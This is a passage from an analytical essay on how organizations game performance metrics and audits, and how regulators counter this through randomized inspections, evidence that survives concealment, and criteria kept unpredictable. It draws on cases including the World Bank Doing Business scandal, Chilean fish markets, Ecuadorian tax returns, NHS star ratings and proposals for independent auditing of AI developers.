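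In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report because of irregularities in the data. An internal review that December found improper changes affecting four countries. China was ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but should have been 85th. In the 2020 edition, the changes had raised Saudi Arabia by one place, lowered Azerbaijan by six, and left the United Arab Emirates' rank unaffected.

The Bank's board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021. It found that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. At the time, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. The changes added less than one point out of 100 to China's score but raised its rank by seven places, because countries' scores were so close. WilmerHale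 also found that staff had changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan at the top of a list of the most improved economies.

Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her own role. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the report in 2017, said she had not pressured him. After hearing from both Georgieva and WilmerHale, the IMF's board concluded in October 2021 that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" improper conduct by her. The Bank's own review had already established that the data were wrong, so the dispute is about who was responsible.

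The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it published WilmerHale's report. A panel of outside academics had recommended that the Bank drop the overall ranking and stop selling advice on how to improve scores. The successor, *Business Ready* (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for ten topics and three broad areas, without an overall ranking. It combines questionnaires for legal and other experts with surveys of companies. The Bank publishes its procedures, the detailed data and the tools needed to recalculate every score.

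Without an overall ranking, changing one answer can no longer move a country seven places in a headline table, so there is less to gain from requesting a change. But anyone can compute a ranking from the published scores, and if investors start using it, the pressure will return. Public data let outsiders catch a score that doesn't follow from the answers. However, the governments being measured still own the Bank, and the data cannot show whether a manager persuaded somebody to reconsider an answer before publication.

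### Buying a committee for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (2007), by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, shows how a buyer can influence a decision shared by several people while avoiding most of the expense that sharing it seems to add.

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority whether to halve the weight of accidents in the safety score. Each member opposes the change and would pay $100,000 to prevent it. A company could buy three votes for a little over $100,000 each. Instead it offers every member $1,000 for a yes vote, or $101,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive.

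If exactly two of the other four members vote yes, a member's vote decides the result. Voting yes then brings a loss of $100,000 from the change and a payment of $101,000, which is $1,000 better than voting no. If more or fewer than two of the others vote yes, the member's vote doesn't affect the result, and voting yes earns $1,000. Voting yes is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the others do. When all five vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, so the company pays only $5,000 in total, and each member ends up $99,000 worse off than if all of them had refused.

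The company never pays the large sum, but the members must believe that it would. If the vote were three to two, every yes vote would be decisive and the company would owe $303,000. Members would not believe that promise from a poor buyer, so the buyer's wealth matters even though it spends hardly any of it.

The scheme also depends on members caring only about the result and the money. If each would pay $20,000 to avoid the guilt or legal risk of taking a bribe, the company must add that amount to every offer, raising its total bill from $5,000 to $105,000. Members who trust one another could agree to refuse, though each could gain $1,000 by breaking the agreement. They are more likely to keep it if they will serve together for years. An opponent of the change could also make counter-offers.

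Above all, the company has to know how each member voted. With a secret ballot it can't, so a member can take the money and vote no. If the committee announces the count, the company can still promise everyone $1,000 for a unanimous yes. That offer is weaker, because a member who expects even one colleague to vote no has nothing to gain from voting yes. Announcing only whether the proposal passed would rule out that offer too. Secrecy also prevents the public from seeing which members regularly vote for weaker rules, so it suits a panel of outside experts better than a legislature whose members answer to voters.

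### When the measured write the criteria

Organizations can influence the criteria they are judged by without bribing anyone or breaking a rule. Lithuania funds its universities partly according to their research output. From the mid-2000s, it gave weight to articles in journals listed in Web of Science, an international database, to reward research of international standing. From 2009, the database added a number of journals run by Lithuanian universities, so academics could publish at home and have the work count as international.

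Policymakers responded with stricter citation thresholds and later with a list of suspended journals whose articles would earn no funding. Universities then offered bonuses for publishing in higher-ranked foreign journals, and researchers moved to new outlets. Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback* summarises a study of the years 2005 to 2022 based on policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews. It attributes the cycle partly to the country's small scientific elite. The same senior scholars did research, ran institutions, evaluated others' work and helped to write the criteria, so they could shape each new rule to suit themselves and adapt to it almost as soon as it appeared.

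The overlap of roles is well documented, but its effect is harder to isolate. Banks and chip makers also adjusted quickly to rules they had not written, and one country's history cannot show how Lithuanian universities would have behaved if outsiders had set the criteria. The study makes a stronger case that adopting a better indicator will not help much if the people who choose it also expect to be judged by it.

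Separating the roles is difficult in a small country, where almost everyone qualified to judge a field also works in it. Foreign evaluators would have less to gain, but they may know little about subjects such as Lithuanian law or literature. An easier partial remedy is to delay new criteria for several years after the committee adopts them, because its members will be less sure which rules would favour them by then.

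### Who should audit AI developers

Six of the companies that build the most powerful AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 3 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies made to the White House in September. Illinois has gone further with the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the voluntary commitments, the companies hire the auditors themselves, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

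Anthropic has separately promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands. It accepts no cash from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which is worth money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them.

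The objection about access is the most serious because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, much as an auditor in Gujarat had. SE Gyges also traces some of METR's funding indirectly to investors in Anthropic, but concedes that the suspected understanding behind one of the grants cannot be proved.

There is a reasonable case for accepting evaluators with ties to the companies. Few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, and most of those who do have worked with people inside them. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave auditors who were independent but easy to mislead. Evaluators with an employee's access can examine how a company trains its models, which an outsider testing the finished product cannot. An evaluator that refuses cash and discloses social ties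 is also doing more than Gujarat's auditors did. Until 2028, Illinois has no compulsory audit to use instead.

The evidence from India and China suggests ways to keep using expert auditors while making them less dependent on the developers they audit. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and decide when an audit ends. The fees would be trivial for companies of this size. Random assignment would be less effective than it was in Gujarat as long as only a handful of organisations can do the work, because each developer would soon get the same auditors again. Side benefits would therefore matter more, and the contracts in China are a reason to count consulting work, free computing and future jobs as payments to auditors.

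Repeating a sample of the tests could work better for AI than for pollution. When an engineer in Gujarat got a different reading from the auditor's, the plant's emissions might have changed in the days between the visits. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, so a second team can run the same tests on the same system. Repeating the audit wouldn't help with judgements about how carefully a company follows its own safety procedures, because two honest auditors may disagree, and it is hard to tell whether a lenient auditor has been influenced or is just generous.

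## Why audits and fines leave some gaming in place

Even an auditor whom nobody can influence has to find violations, and somebody has to punish them. The modern theory of how often to check for violations and how severely to punish them comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*.

Becker treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice, which a person makes when it promises more than the alternatives. Suppose a violation is worth g to a firm, the regulator detects it with probability p, and the fine is F. A firm that cares only about its average payoff complies if

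pF ≥ g.

If g is $10,000 and F is $40,000, the regulator has to catch at least one violator in four, assuming a convicted firm keeps what it gained. In the licensing scheme, a convicted firm also loses its licence, so catching one in five is enough.

Only the product of the chance of detection, p, and the fine, F, matters to such a firm. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent chance of detection, which deters people as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance. Inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy seems to be to audit rarely and set very large fines.

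Even in this simple theory, the best policy leaves some violations in place. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them. Polinsky and Shavell answer that enforcement should stop slightly short of making the expected fine equal the harm, because the last offences it would deter do only slightly more harm than they benefit the offender. This argument counts an offender's gain as a benefit to society. A regulator who gives no weight to the profits from an undeserved licence would enforce more strictly, but would still stop adding inspectors when the next one would cost more than the harm they could prevent.

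Becker also had some evidence against relying on severe punishment. In estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. He inferred that the offenders liked risk. A company that can spread its risk over forty plants has little reason to treat a rare fine as worse than its average cost, even if it doesn't like risk.

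### Inspectors who decide case by case

The regulator in Becker's model commits to a detection rate. Many real inspectors decide as they go, and prefer to visit firms where they expect to find violations. Game theorists call this situation the *inspection game*.

Suppose again that a violation is worth 10 to a firm, and that a firm that is caught loses this gain and pays a fine of 40. If inspectors find every violation at the firms they visit, the formula from the licensing scheme applies, and violating stops being profitable once they visit 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent, of firms. An inspection costs the agency 2, and catching a violator is worth 20 to it.

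If inspectors visited more than 20 per cent of firms, every firm would comply. The visits would then find nothing, and the agency would stop paying for them. If inspectors visited fewer than 20 per cent, every firm would violate, and each visit would bring in 20 at a cost of 2, so the agency would send out more inspectors. Inspection therefore settles at 20 per cent. The agency will keep to that rate only if the average visit brings in exactly what it costs. If a share q of firms violate, this means 20q = 2, so 10 per cent of firms violate.

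Now the government raises the fine to 90. Firms are willing to comply at a lower inspection rate, 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent, so inspections fall to that level, half the previous rate. But an inspection still costs 2 and catching a violation is still worth 20, so 10 per cent of firms still violate.

An agency that can commit to an inspection rate does much better than one that cannot. Suppose an uncaught violation does harm of 20 and catching it prevents the harm. An agency that promises to inspect slightly more than 20 per cent of firms, and keeps the promise, faces almost no violations and spends about 0.4 per firm. An agency that cannot commit spends the same 0.4 on inspections, but 8 per cent of firms violate and escape, which adds harm of 1.6 per firm and brings the total to 2. When the fine rises to 90, the committed agency's spending drops to 0.2 per firm. The other agency also spends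 0.2 less on inspections, but its total stays at 2 because more violations go uncaught and do an extra 0.2 of harm per firm.

To keep the promise, the agency must pay every year for inspections that find nothing, and that spending is hard to defend when someone proposes to cut its budget. A legislature can help by fixing the number of inspections in law, or by requiring the agency to choose which firms to inspect by lottery. Without such a rule, the agency can reduce violations by making inspections cheaper. If an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, only 5 per cent of firms would violate.

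The fine does matter when an agency is short of staff. If the agency can visit at most 15 per cent of firms, every firm violates the rules when the fine is 40, but only 10 per cent do when it is 90. The example treats firms as identical. If they differ and the inspectors can't tell them apart, the 10 per cent who violate will be those with the most to gain or the best means of escaping punishment.

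### Paying not to be caught

The analysis so far has treated a firm's chance of being caught as fixed, but the firm can lower it by paying for false records, for lawyers who slow down an investigation, or for software like Volkswagen's. *Avoidance spending* is whatever an agent spends to lower its chance of being caught or punished. In 1990, the economist Arun Malik analysed how it affects the best size of fine, and Chris Sanchirico, Jacob Nussim and Avraham Tabbach have since studied it further.

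Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a firm, which keeps that gain even if it pays a fine. The regulator audits 30 per cent of firms. If a firm spends an amount *a* on avoidance, an audit finds the violation with probability 0.9e^(−*a*), so each extra unit of spending cuts that probability by about 63 per cent. With a fine of 40, a firm that can't spend on avoidance expects to pay 0.3 × 0.9 × 40 = 10.8 if it violates, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so it complies.

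A firm that can hide the violation chooses a to minimise

a + 10.8e^(−a).

The firm keeps spending until one more unit would save only one unit in expected fines. With this formula, that happens at a = 2.38, when the expected fine has fallen to 1. The violation then costs the firm 3.38 in total and brings in 10, so the firm goes ahead.

A higher fine makes the firm spend more on hiding, as the table shows.

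| Fine | Avoidance spending | Expected fine | Total cost to the firm | Chance of paying the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.38 | 1 | 3.38 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 4.68 | 1 | 5.68 | 0.25% |
| 4,000 | 6.98 | 1 | 7.98 | 0.025% |
| 30,000 | 9.00 | 1 | 10.00 | 0.003% |

Each tenfold increase in the fine adds only 2.3 to the cost of violating, all of it money the firm wastes on concealment. The fine has to reach about 30,000, three thousand times the gain from violating, before the firm complies. Auditing every firm while keeping the fine at 40 would not be enough either, because violating would still cost only 4.58.

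The result changes if some evidence survives whatever the firm does. Suppose customers and suppliers keep their own records, so an audit always has at least a 30 per cent chance of finding the violation. The firm can reduce the chance to that minimum by spending 1.10, and spending more won't lower it further. Its chance of paying the fine is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and the total cost of violating is 1.10 + 0.09F. A fine of about 99 is enough to deter the violation.

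Evidence that survives concealment matters even more when the company is large. If one method of concealment works at all forty of its plants, the company can spend 6.07 in total, expect to pay 1 in fines, and collect 400. If enough evidence survives to give an audit of each plant at least a 30 per cent chance of success, a fine of about 111 per plant deters the company, which is only slightly more than the 99 that deters a firm with one plant.

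The figure of 30,000 depends on the assumed exponential form. If spending a reduced the auditor's chance to 0.9/(1 + a) instead, concealment would become expensive much sooner. A firm would still violate at a fine of 40, but a fine of about 112 would deter it, even if it could tamper with all the evidence. A regulator rarely knows which formula is closer to the truth. It can more easily ask what evidence a determined firm could not destroy or falsify, and try to obtain that before seeking a larger fine.

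### Why fines cannot keep rising

A fine of 30,000 would also face practical limits, the simplest being that a firm can't pay more than it owns. A wealthy company can pay more than a small one, but it may leave the risky work to a subsidiary or contractor with few assets. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the parent in such cases, at least for the part the smaller party can't pay.

Regulators can also reduce the fine they need by punishing dangerous conduct before it does damage. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the regulator acts only after a spill, it needs a fine of $10 million, which the owner may not have. A $1 million fine for using the tank provides the same incentive. This assumes that the regulator can find the tank, which is easier to hide than a spill.

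Mistakes limit fines too. If courts acquit a share ε₁ of the violators whom inspectors bring before them, and convict a share ε₂ of the innocent, a violation pays when the gain exceeds

(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)pF.

Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because a firm that may be fined anyway has less to gain from staying honest. Suppose the chance of an audit (p) is 25 per cent and the fine (F) is $4,000. If audits wrongly acquit 20 per cent of guilty firms and wrongly convict 10 per cent of honest ones, the largest gain from gaming that the fine can deter falls from $1,000 to $700.

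Raising the fine restores deterrence, but honest firms then bear much of the cost. Suppose the regulator audits 30 per cent of firms and wrongly convicts 1 per cent of the honest ones it audits. An honest firm expects to lose about 0.3 if the fine is 99, but 90 if the fine is 30,000, which is nine times what it could have gained by cheating. Many honest firms would leave the industry, and those that stayed would also have reason to hire lawyers and hide ambiguous records.

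Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh. Becker notes that this would make very large penalties less attractive. He adds that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out. A fine of 30,000 that courts reduce or refuse to impose may deter less than a fine of 99 that they always impose.

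Larger fines also give firms more reason to appeal. A firm that cares only about its average payoff will spend up to 10 per cent of a fine on lawyers who improve its chance of overturning the fine by ten percentage points. That is about 10 when the fine is 99, and 3,000 when it is 30,000. The agency then has to spend more on its own case or settle. Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements weaken deterrence, since an offender agrees to one only if it expects to do worse in court. A firm would also pay more to corrupt the people enforcing a larger fine.

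A regulator that imposes the highest possible fine for a small violation cannot impose a higher one for a large violation. Polinsky and Shavell describe a polluter that does $100 of harm with every gallon it dumps in a lake. If its expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, it has a reason to stop at one. If one gallon already brings the maximum fine, dumping four more does not increase it.

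### Banned fish in Chilean markets

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Hake is popular, cheap and badly overfished. The boats work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, decided to police the street markets instead. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak designed a randomised trial of Sernapesca's September 2015 inspections, which they describe in *Slippery Fish* (2022).

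Fish sellers in Chile travel in groups, called circuits, that set up in different markets on different days. The trial covered 106 circuits and 280 markets. Sernapesca sent inspectors to 83 of the circuits and left 23 without the new inspections. A seller caught with fresh hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors kept to a regular timetable in 39 of the inspected circuits and changed the day of the visit from week to week in the other 44. Separately, they visited some circuits once a week and others more often.

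To find out what sellers did when no inspector was there, the researchers hired 29 mystery shoppers and trained them to look like ordinary customers. Most were women between 40 and 50, like most of the real customers. They made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake each time, whether or not they could see any.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points relative to markets without them. But sellers found two ways around the ban. Some kept hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban. The law forbade selling frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine sellers for it. Many sellers told shoppers that the "frozen" fish was really fresh, and stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to offer it.

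When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also counted hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points, and they could no longer rule out chance. Unpredictable visits reduced all hake sales by 19 points, while predictable visits reduced them by 6, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two was unlikely to be due to chance. These reductions are in addition to a 36-point fall in the comparison markets over the same weeks.

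This seems to be partly because sellers learned where inspectors went. The same seller was more likely to offer hake in a market that inspectors had not visited than in one they had. This part of the evidence is weaker because Sernapesca itself chose which markets in a circuit to visit.

Sellers also became better at concealment. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding it or calling it frozen. Almost all the sellers who still sold hake after four inspections did the same. In markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected market, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake once inspections had begun.

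Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak modelled this learning, assuming that sellers learn more from each visit about what inspectors overlook. In their simulations, the fine is 18 times the average gain from selling, hiding the fish costs a tenth of the gain, and an experienced seller can escape a fine on up to 70 per cent of visits. A seller with an average gain who displays the hake openly stops selling it when the daily chance of an inspection exceeds 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. One who has fully learned to hide it keeps selling until the chance reaches 16.7 per cent, so inspectors have to visit three times as often to have the same effect.

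Frequent inspections could therefore backfire for a while by helping sellers learn faster. Sales fell by 16 points in circuits that inspectors visited once a week and by only 7 points in circuits they visited more often. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak present this as a finding, but a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the trial lasted only a month. In their model, more frequent visits work better again in the long run, once sellers have little left to learn. This evidence is too weak to justify cutting inspections. The case for changing what inspectors look for is stronger, since hiding fish in a cooler no longer works once inspectors open the coolers.

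The researchers also tested a consumer campaign. Sernapesca sent letters to households in some neighbourhoods, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people not to buy hake in September. This reduced hake sales by about 13 points, though with a wide margin of error. In markets that had the campaign but no inspections, sellers didn't hide or freeze the fish. The campaign reduced the gain from illegal sales rather than raising the chance of detection, and hiding fish doesn't make up for a lack of customers. Chile's government later chose to expand the campaign.

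### Unreported revenue in Ecuador

A tax authority can obtain evidence that a firm doesn't control by asking the firm's customers what they bought. In Ecuador, businesses that want to deduct purchases from their value-added tax have to list what they paid each supplier. The tax authority can combine these lists with credit card, customs and bank records to calculate a minimum for each firm's revenue. In 2011 and 2012, it used this information systematically for the first time, and emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct corporate tax returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010 that had reported less revenue than this minimum.

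*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares firms' tax returns before and after Ecuador's tax authority emailed them to ask for corrections. Between 11 and 19 per cent of firms filed a correction, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have received theirs and ignored it. They risked little, because the law allowed the authority to prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice in person, which it couldn't afford to do on this scale.

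Firms that did respond fitted their corrections closely to what the authority knew. The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated the authority's revenue figure. More than a third of the firms that corrected those returns entered exactly that figure, and those that raised their reported revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. The notices for 2008 mentioned a gap but didn't give its size, and firms raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar. Since the authority's figure was a minimum, many firms were probably still hiding revenue after correcting their returns.

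At the same time, firms raised their claimed costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Corporate tax depends on profit, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. When a notice stated the amount of unreported revenue, taxable profit rose by less than four cents for each dollar stated. Customers' records had made revenue hard to hide, but the authority had no complete record of costs. On their returns, firms most often changed the line for "Other Administrative Costs", which would be especially hard for an auditor to check.

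The tax years were already over, so firms could change only what they reported. Honest mistakes can't easily explain the pattern. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all, and over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000. A firm that had forgotten a branch of its business would add revenue and costs in roughly their usual proportions, but Carrillo and colleagues found no such relationship.

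But some of the added costs may have been real. The authority was more likely to audit firms that reported low profits for their size, so a firm hiding profit also had a reason to hide costs and look small. In 26 per cent of all returns for 2009 and 2010, declared costs were below what the firm's suppliers and customs records showed. A firm forced to admit its revenue could then claim genuine costs it had left out. The data can't show how much of the 96 cents was fictitious.

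The tax authority collected about $2 million from the notices. It would have collected about $23 million if the firms that corrected their returns had raised their reported revenue to the authority's figure without changing their reported costs, and $193 million if all the firms with notices for 2009 and 2010 had done so. These larger sums are upper limits, since some firms did have further costs to deduct.

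Chilean sellers responded to inspections by hiding the fish. Ecuadorian firms conceded the figure that the tax authority could check, but changed their reported costs, which it couldn't. To prevent such responses, an authority needs evidence that firms can't hide, covering everything the penalty depends on. Carrillo and colleagues suggest allowing firms to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. That would stop firms from deducting costs they never had, but a firm with genuine costs and poor records would pay tax on profits it never made.

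### Random audits in Brazil

Audits have worked better where officials could not predict them and prosecutions sometimes followed. Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, chooses municipalities by lottery and examines how they have spent federal money. Looking honest doesn't exempt a mayor, and the agency can't gradually limit its audits to places where it expects to find problems. The lottery gives the agency some of the commitment that inspectors lack in the inspection game.

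Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. The lottery decided which municipalities had already been audited, so the comparison gives a fair estimate of the effect of an earlier audit. According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from IDP, a Brazilian university, there were 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat audits.

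A past audit reduced corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' choices to these results and concluded that most of the reduction came from fear of consequences other than losing an election. This fits Becker's condition, since an audit that raises the perceived chance of punishment makes corruption less attractive even if the law stays the same. In Ecuador, by contrast, the authority had detected the false returns but could seldom punish the firms that ignored it.

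The effect is valuable but small, and about nine-tenths of the corruption remained. The effect might be even smaller than it looks, because if corruption is measured by what auditors find, a municipality that learned from its first audit how to hide corruption would look cleaner in its second. Judging Chile's inspections by the number of visible fish would have created the same problem, so the mystery shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display.

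## Secret, random and deliberately vague criteria

Mayors in Brazil's audit lottery knew what auditors would examine but could not know whether they would come. A designer can also keep secret which criteria will count. If a regulator announces that it will score either valve maintenance or operator training this year, without saying which, a plant that neglects one of them risks being scored on it.

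In 1830 Jeremy Bentham proposed that candidates in civil service examinations should not know in advance which parts of a subject would be tested. They would then have to study all of it, making "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote the passage and describe some modern versions, including the U.S. News ranking of American law schools. The magazine published the ranking's exact weights, and some schools created temporary jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would become less open about its method.

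### Star ratings in English health care

From 2001 to 2005, officials rated each hospital and ambulance service in England's National Health Service (NHS) from zero to three stars every year, based on about 50 targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found large improvements in the reported figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 to 22 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

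Some of the improvement came from gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of the services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" the response times. Some records showed a spike at eight minutes, as if someone had lowered the times that fell between eight and nine. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

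Nobody systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. In 2004/05, 96 per cent of emergency patients were within the four-hour limit according to official figures, but only 77 per cent were according to a survey of patients. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that a later audit, carried out after a tip from whistle-blowers, found that six of 31 ambulance services had failed to record response times accurately.

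For the first two years of the ratings, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how officials would score them. After demands for more openness, the inspectorate that took over the third set of ratings published its list of targets during the year those ratings covered. In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, Bevan, who had recently run the inspectorate's office for performance information, and Hood (2004) argued instead for more unpredictability, through unannounced inspections and uncertainty about how much each target would count. They gave the example of a Soviet nail factory, probably mythical, that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who didn't know whether the planners would count tonnes or nails would have had to make a more sensible mixture.

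They wanted only some randomness, because managers who can predict nothing may stop planning and treat the ratings as a lottery. Their 2006 article proposed criteria that would be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time".

The star ratings are not a good test of this idea, because hiding a formula does little when the organisations being rated can easily guess its main component. In 2001 the National Audit Office found improper changes to waiting lists at nine NHS organisations, three of which had been making them for about three years or more. No rating formula had been published at the time, but everyone knew that long waits were a government priority.

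### Two tasks and a coin

Ederer and colleagues worked out when unpredictability helps. In their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, and the designer wants a reasonable amount of both. Effort on one task is λ times as burdensome to the agent as effort on the other, but only the agent knows which.

If the designer pays the same rate for both tasks, the agent does only the easier one. A designer who knew which task the agent found harder could get it to do both by paying λ times as much for the harder one. A designer who doesn't know can't solve the problem by offering two contracts, each with a higher rate for a different task, because each agent prefers the contract that pays extra for the task it finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of openly stated linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, however small the difference in difficulty.

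Choosing the rewarded task by coin toss can lead a cautious owner to spend on both tasks. Suppose a plant has set aside $120,000 for safety. Each point of valve maintenance costs $4,000 and each point of operator training costs $6,000, so the cost ratio λ is 1.5. At the end of the year the regulator tosses a coin to choose one of the tasks, then cuts the plant's annual fee by $20,000 for each point on that task. The last column of the table gives the certain sum that a cautious owner would accept in place of the gamble. This owner values money by its square root, so four times as much money is only twice as good.

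| Points earned | Fee cut if valves count | Fee cut if training counts | Average | Worth to a cautious owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for valves, 0 for training | $600,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 18 for valves, 8 for training | $360,000 | $160,000 | $260,000 | $250,000 |
| 12 for each | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

The cautious owner does best with 18 points for valves and 8 for training. An owner who cares only about the average puts everything into valves, just as they would if the regulator had openly promised $10,000 a point for either task.

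Ederer and colleagues use a different formula for caution and let the losing task earn something too. If the agent works on both tasks, the gap between its efforts is

gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where β is the reward per unit on the winning task, k is the fraction of that reward the losing task earns, and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. With λ at 1.5 and k at zero, the gap is 0.41/(rβ). An agent that is half as cautious therefore leaves a gap twice as wide, and one that is not cautious enough drops the expensive task altogether. The two payment rules also have to differ sharply. If the losing task earns half the reward, the gap is nearly seven times as wide as when it earns nothing, and if it earns two-thirds or more, even the most cautious agent ignores the expensive task.

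The coin toss has a price, because cautious agents want compensation for the extra risk. Openness is better if the designer knows which task is cheap, if the agent is not cautious enough to work on both, or if the designer's wish for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for the cheap task. When the designer values balance highly, Ederer and colleagues find three situations in which opacity wins:

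- The two tasks cost the agent almost the same, so balancing them is cheap.
- The agent is very cautious and the measurements are precise.
- Measurement errors are tiny, or affect both tasks alike. Paying for both tasks normally averages out some of the error, and in these cases the designer loses little by giving that up.

In each of these limiting cases, the designer does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found cheap.

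### Agents that can absorb the risk

A company with forty such plants can escape most of the pressure that leads a single-plant owner to train its operators. If the regulator tosses a separate coin for each plant and the company spends everything on valves, its fees fall by an average of $12 million, compared with a certain $9.6 million if it balances its spending. The gamble has only about an 8 per cent chance of doing worse than balanced spending, and even an owner with the square-root attitude to money would value it at about $11.9 million. The large company therefore does not train its operators.

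The regulator could toss one coin for the whole company, which would then risk getting nothing if all its plants worked on the same task. But the company could put sixteen plants entirely on valves and the other twenty-four entirely on training. It would earn 480 points on each task and be sure of $9.6 million however the coin landed, even though no plant did both. Shareholders who own stakes in many companies may also not mind the risk that one of them gets nothing.

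An open rule can do better here. If the regulator bases each plant's fee on the lower of its two scores, the owner's best plan is 12 points for each task, whatever their attitude to risk. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated open contracts could in principle beat the coin toss. They leave out such contracts because these are often hard to design and understand, but "the lower of two scores" is easy to explain. But this rule punishes a plant for one unlucky measurement, so the regulator has to measure both tasks well.

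Instead of tossing a coin, a designer could choose between the payment rules after seeing the results. A designer who wants to pay as little as possible will choose the rule that rewards the weaker task, so agents balance their efforts more than they would under a coin toss.

### How secrets get out

The regulator in the example tosses its coin after the plant has spent its money, so the plant cannot discover the result in advance. A secret formula that stays the same from year to year is easier to defeat. If a score is a weighted sum of ten items, with no random error, a company can calculate all the weights from the scores of ten sufficiently different plants. A company with forty plants can do this after one round of inspections, while the owner of a single plant might need ten years. Random errors slow everyone down, but the large company still learns faster, and a consultant with many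 clients can estimate the weights and sell them.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) warns that officials may also reveal the secret, particularly if their superiors judge them by the same results. He recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as examiners do with test papers. People who know what kinds of questions usually come up will still have an advantage.

Firms can also hire people who know the secret. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects a sample of large accounting firms' audits and keeps its plans confidential. After doing badly in these inspections, KPMG began hiring former employees of the board in 2015, one of whom brought confidential information about which audits the board would inspect. Someone still at the board later leaked more. KPMG staff reviewed and revised the paperwork for some of those audits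 before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in 2017, after an internal tip, and agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. If the board had chosen its sample only after the audit files were final, no list could have leaked before then.

### Fairness and due process

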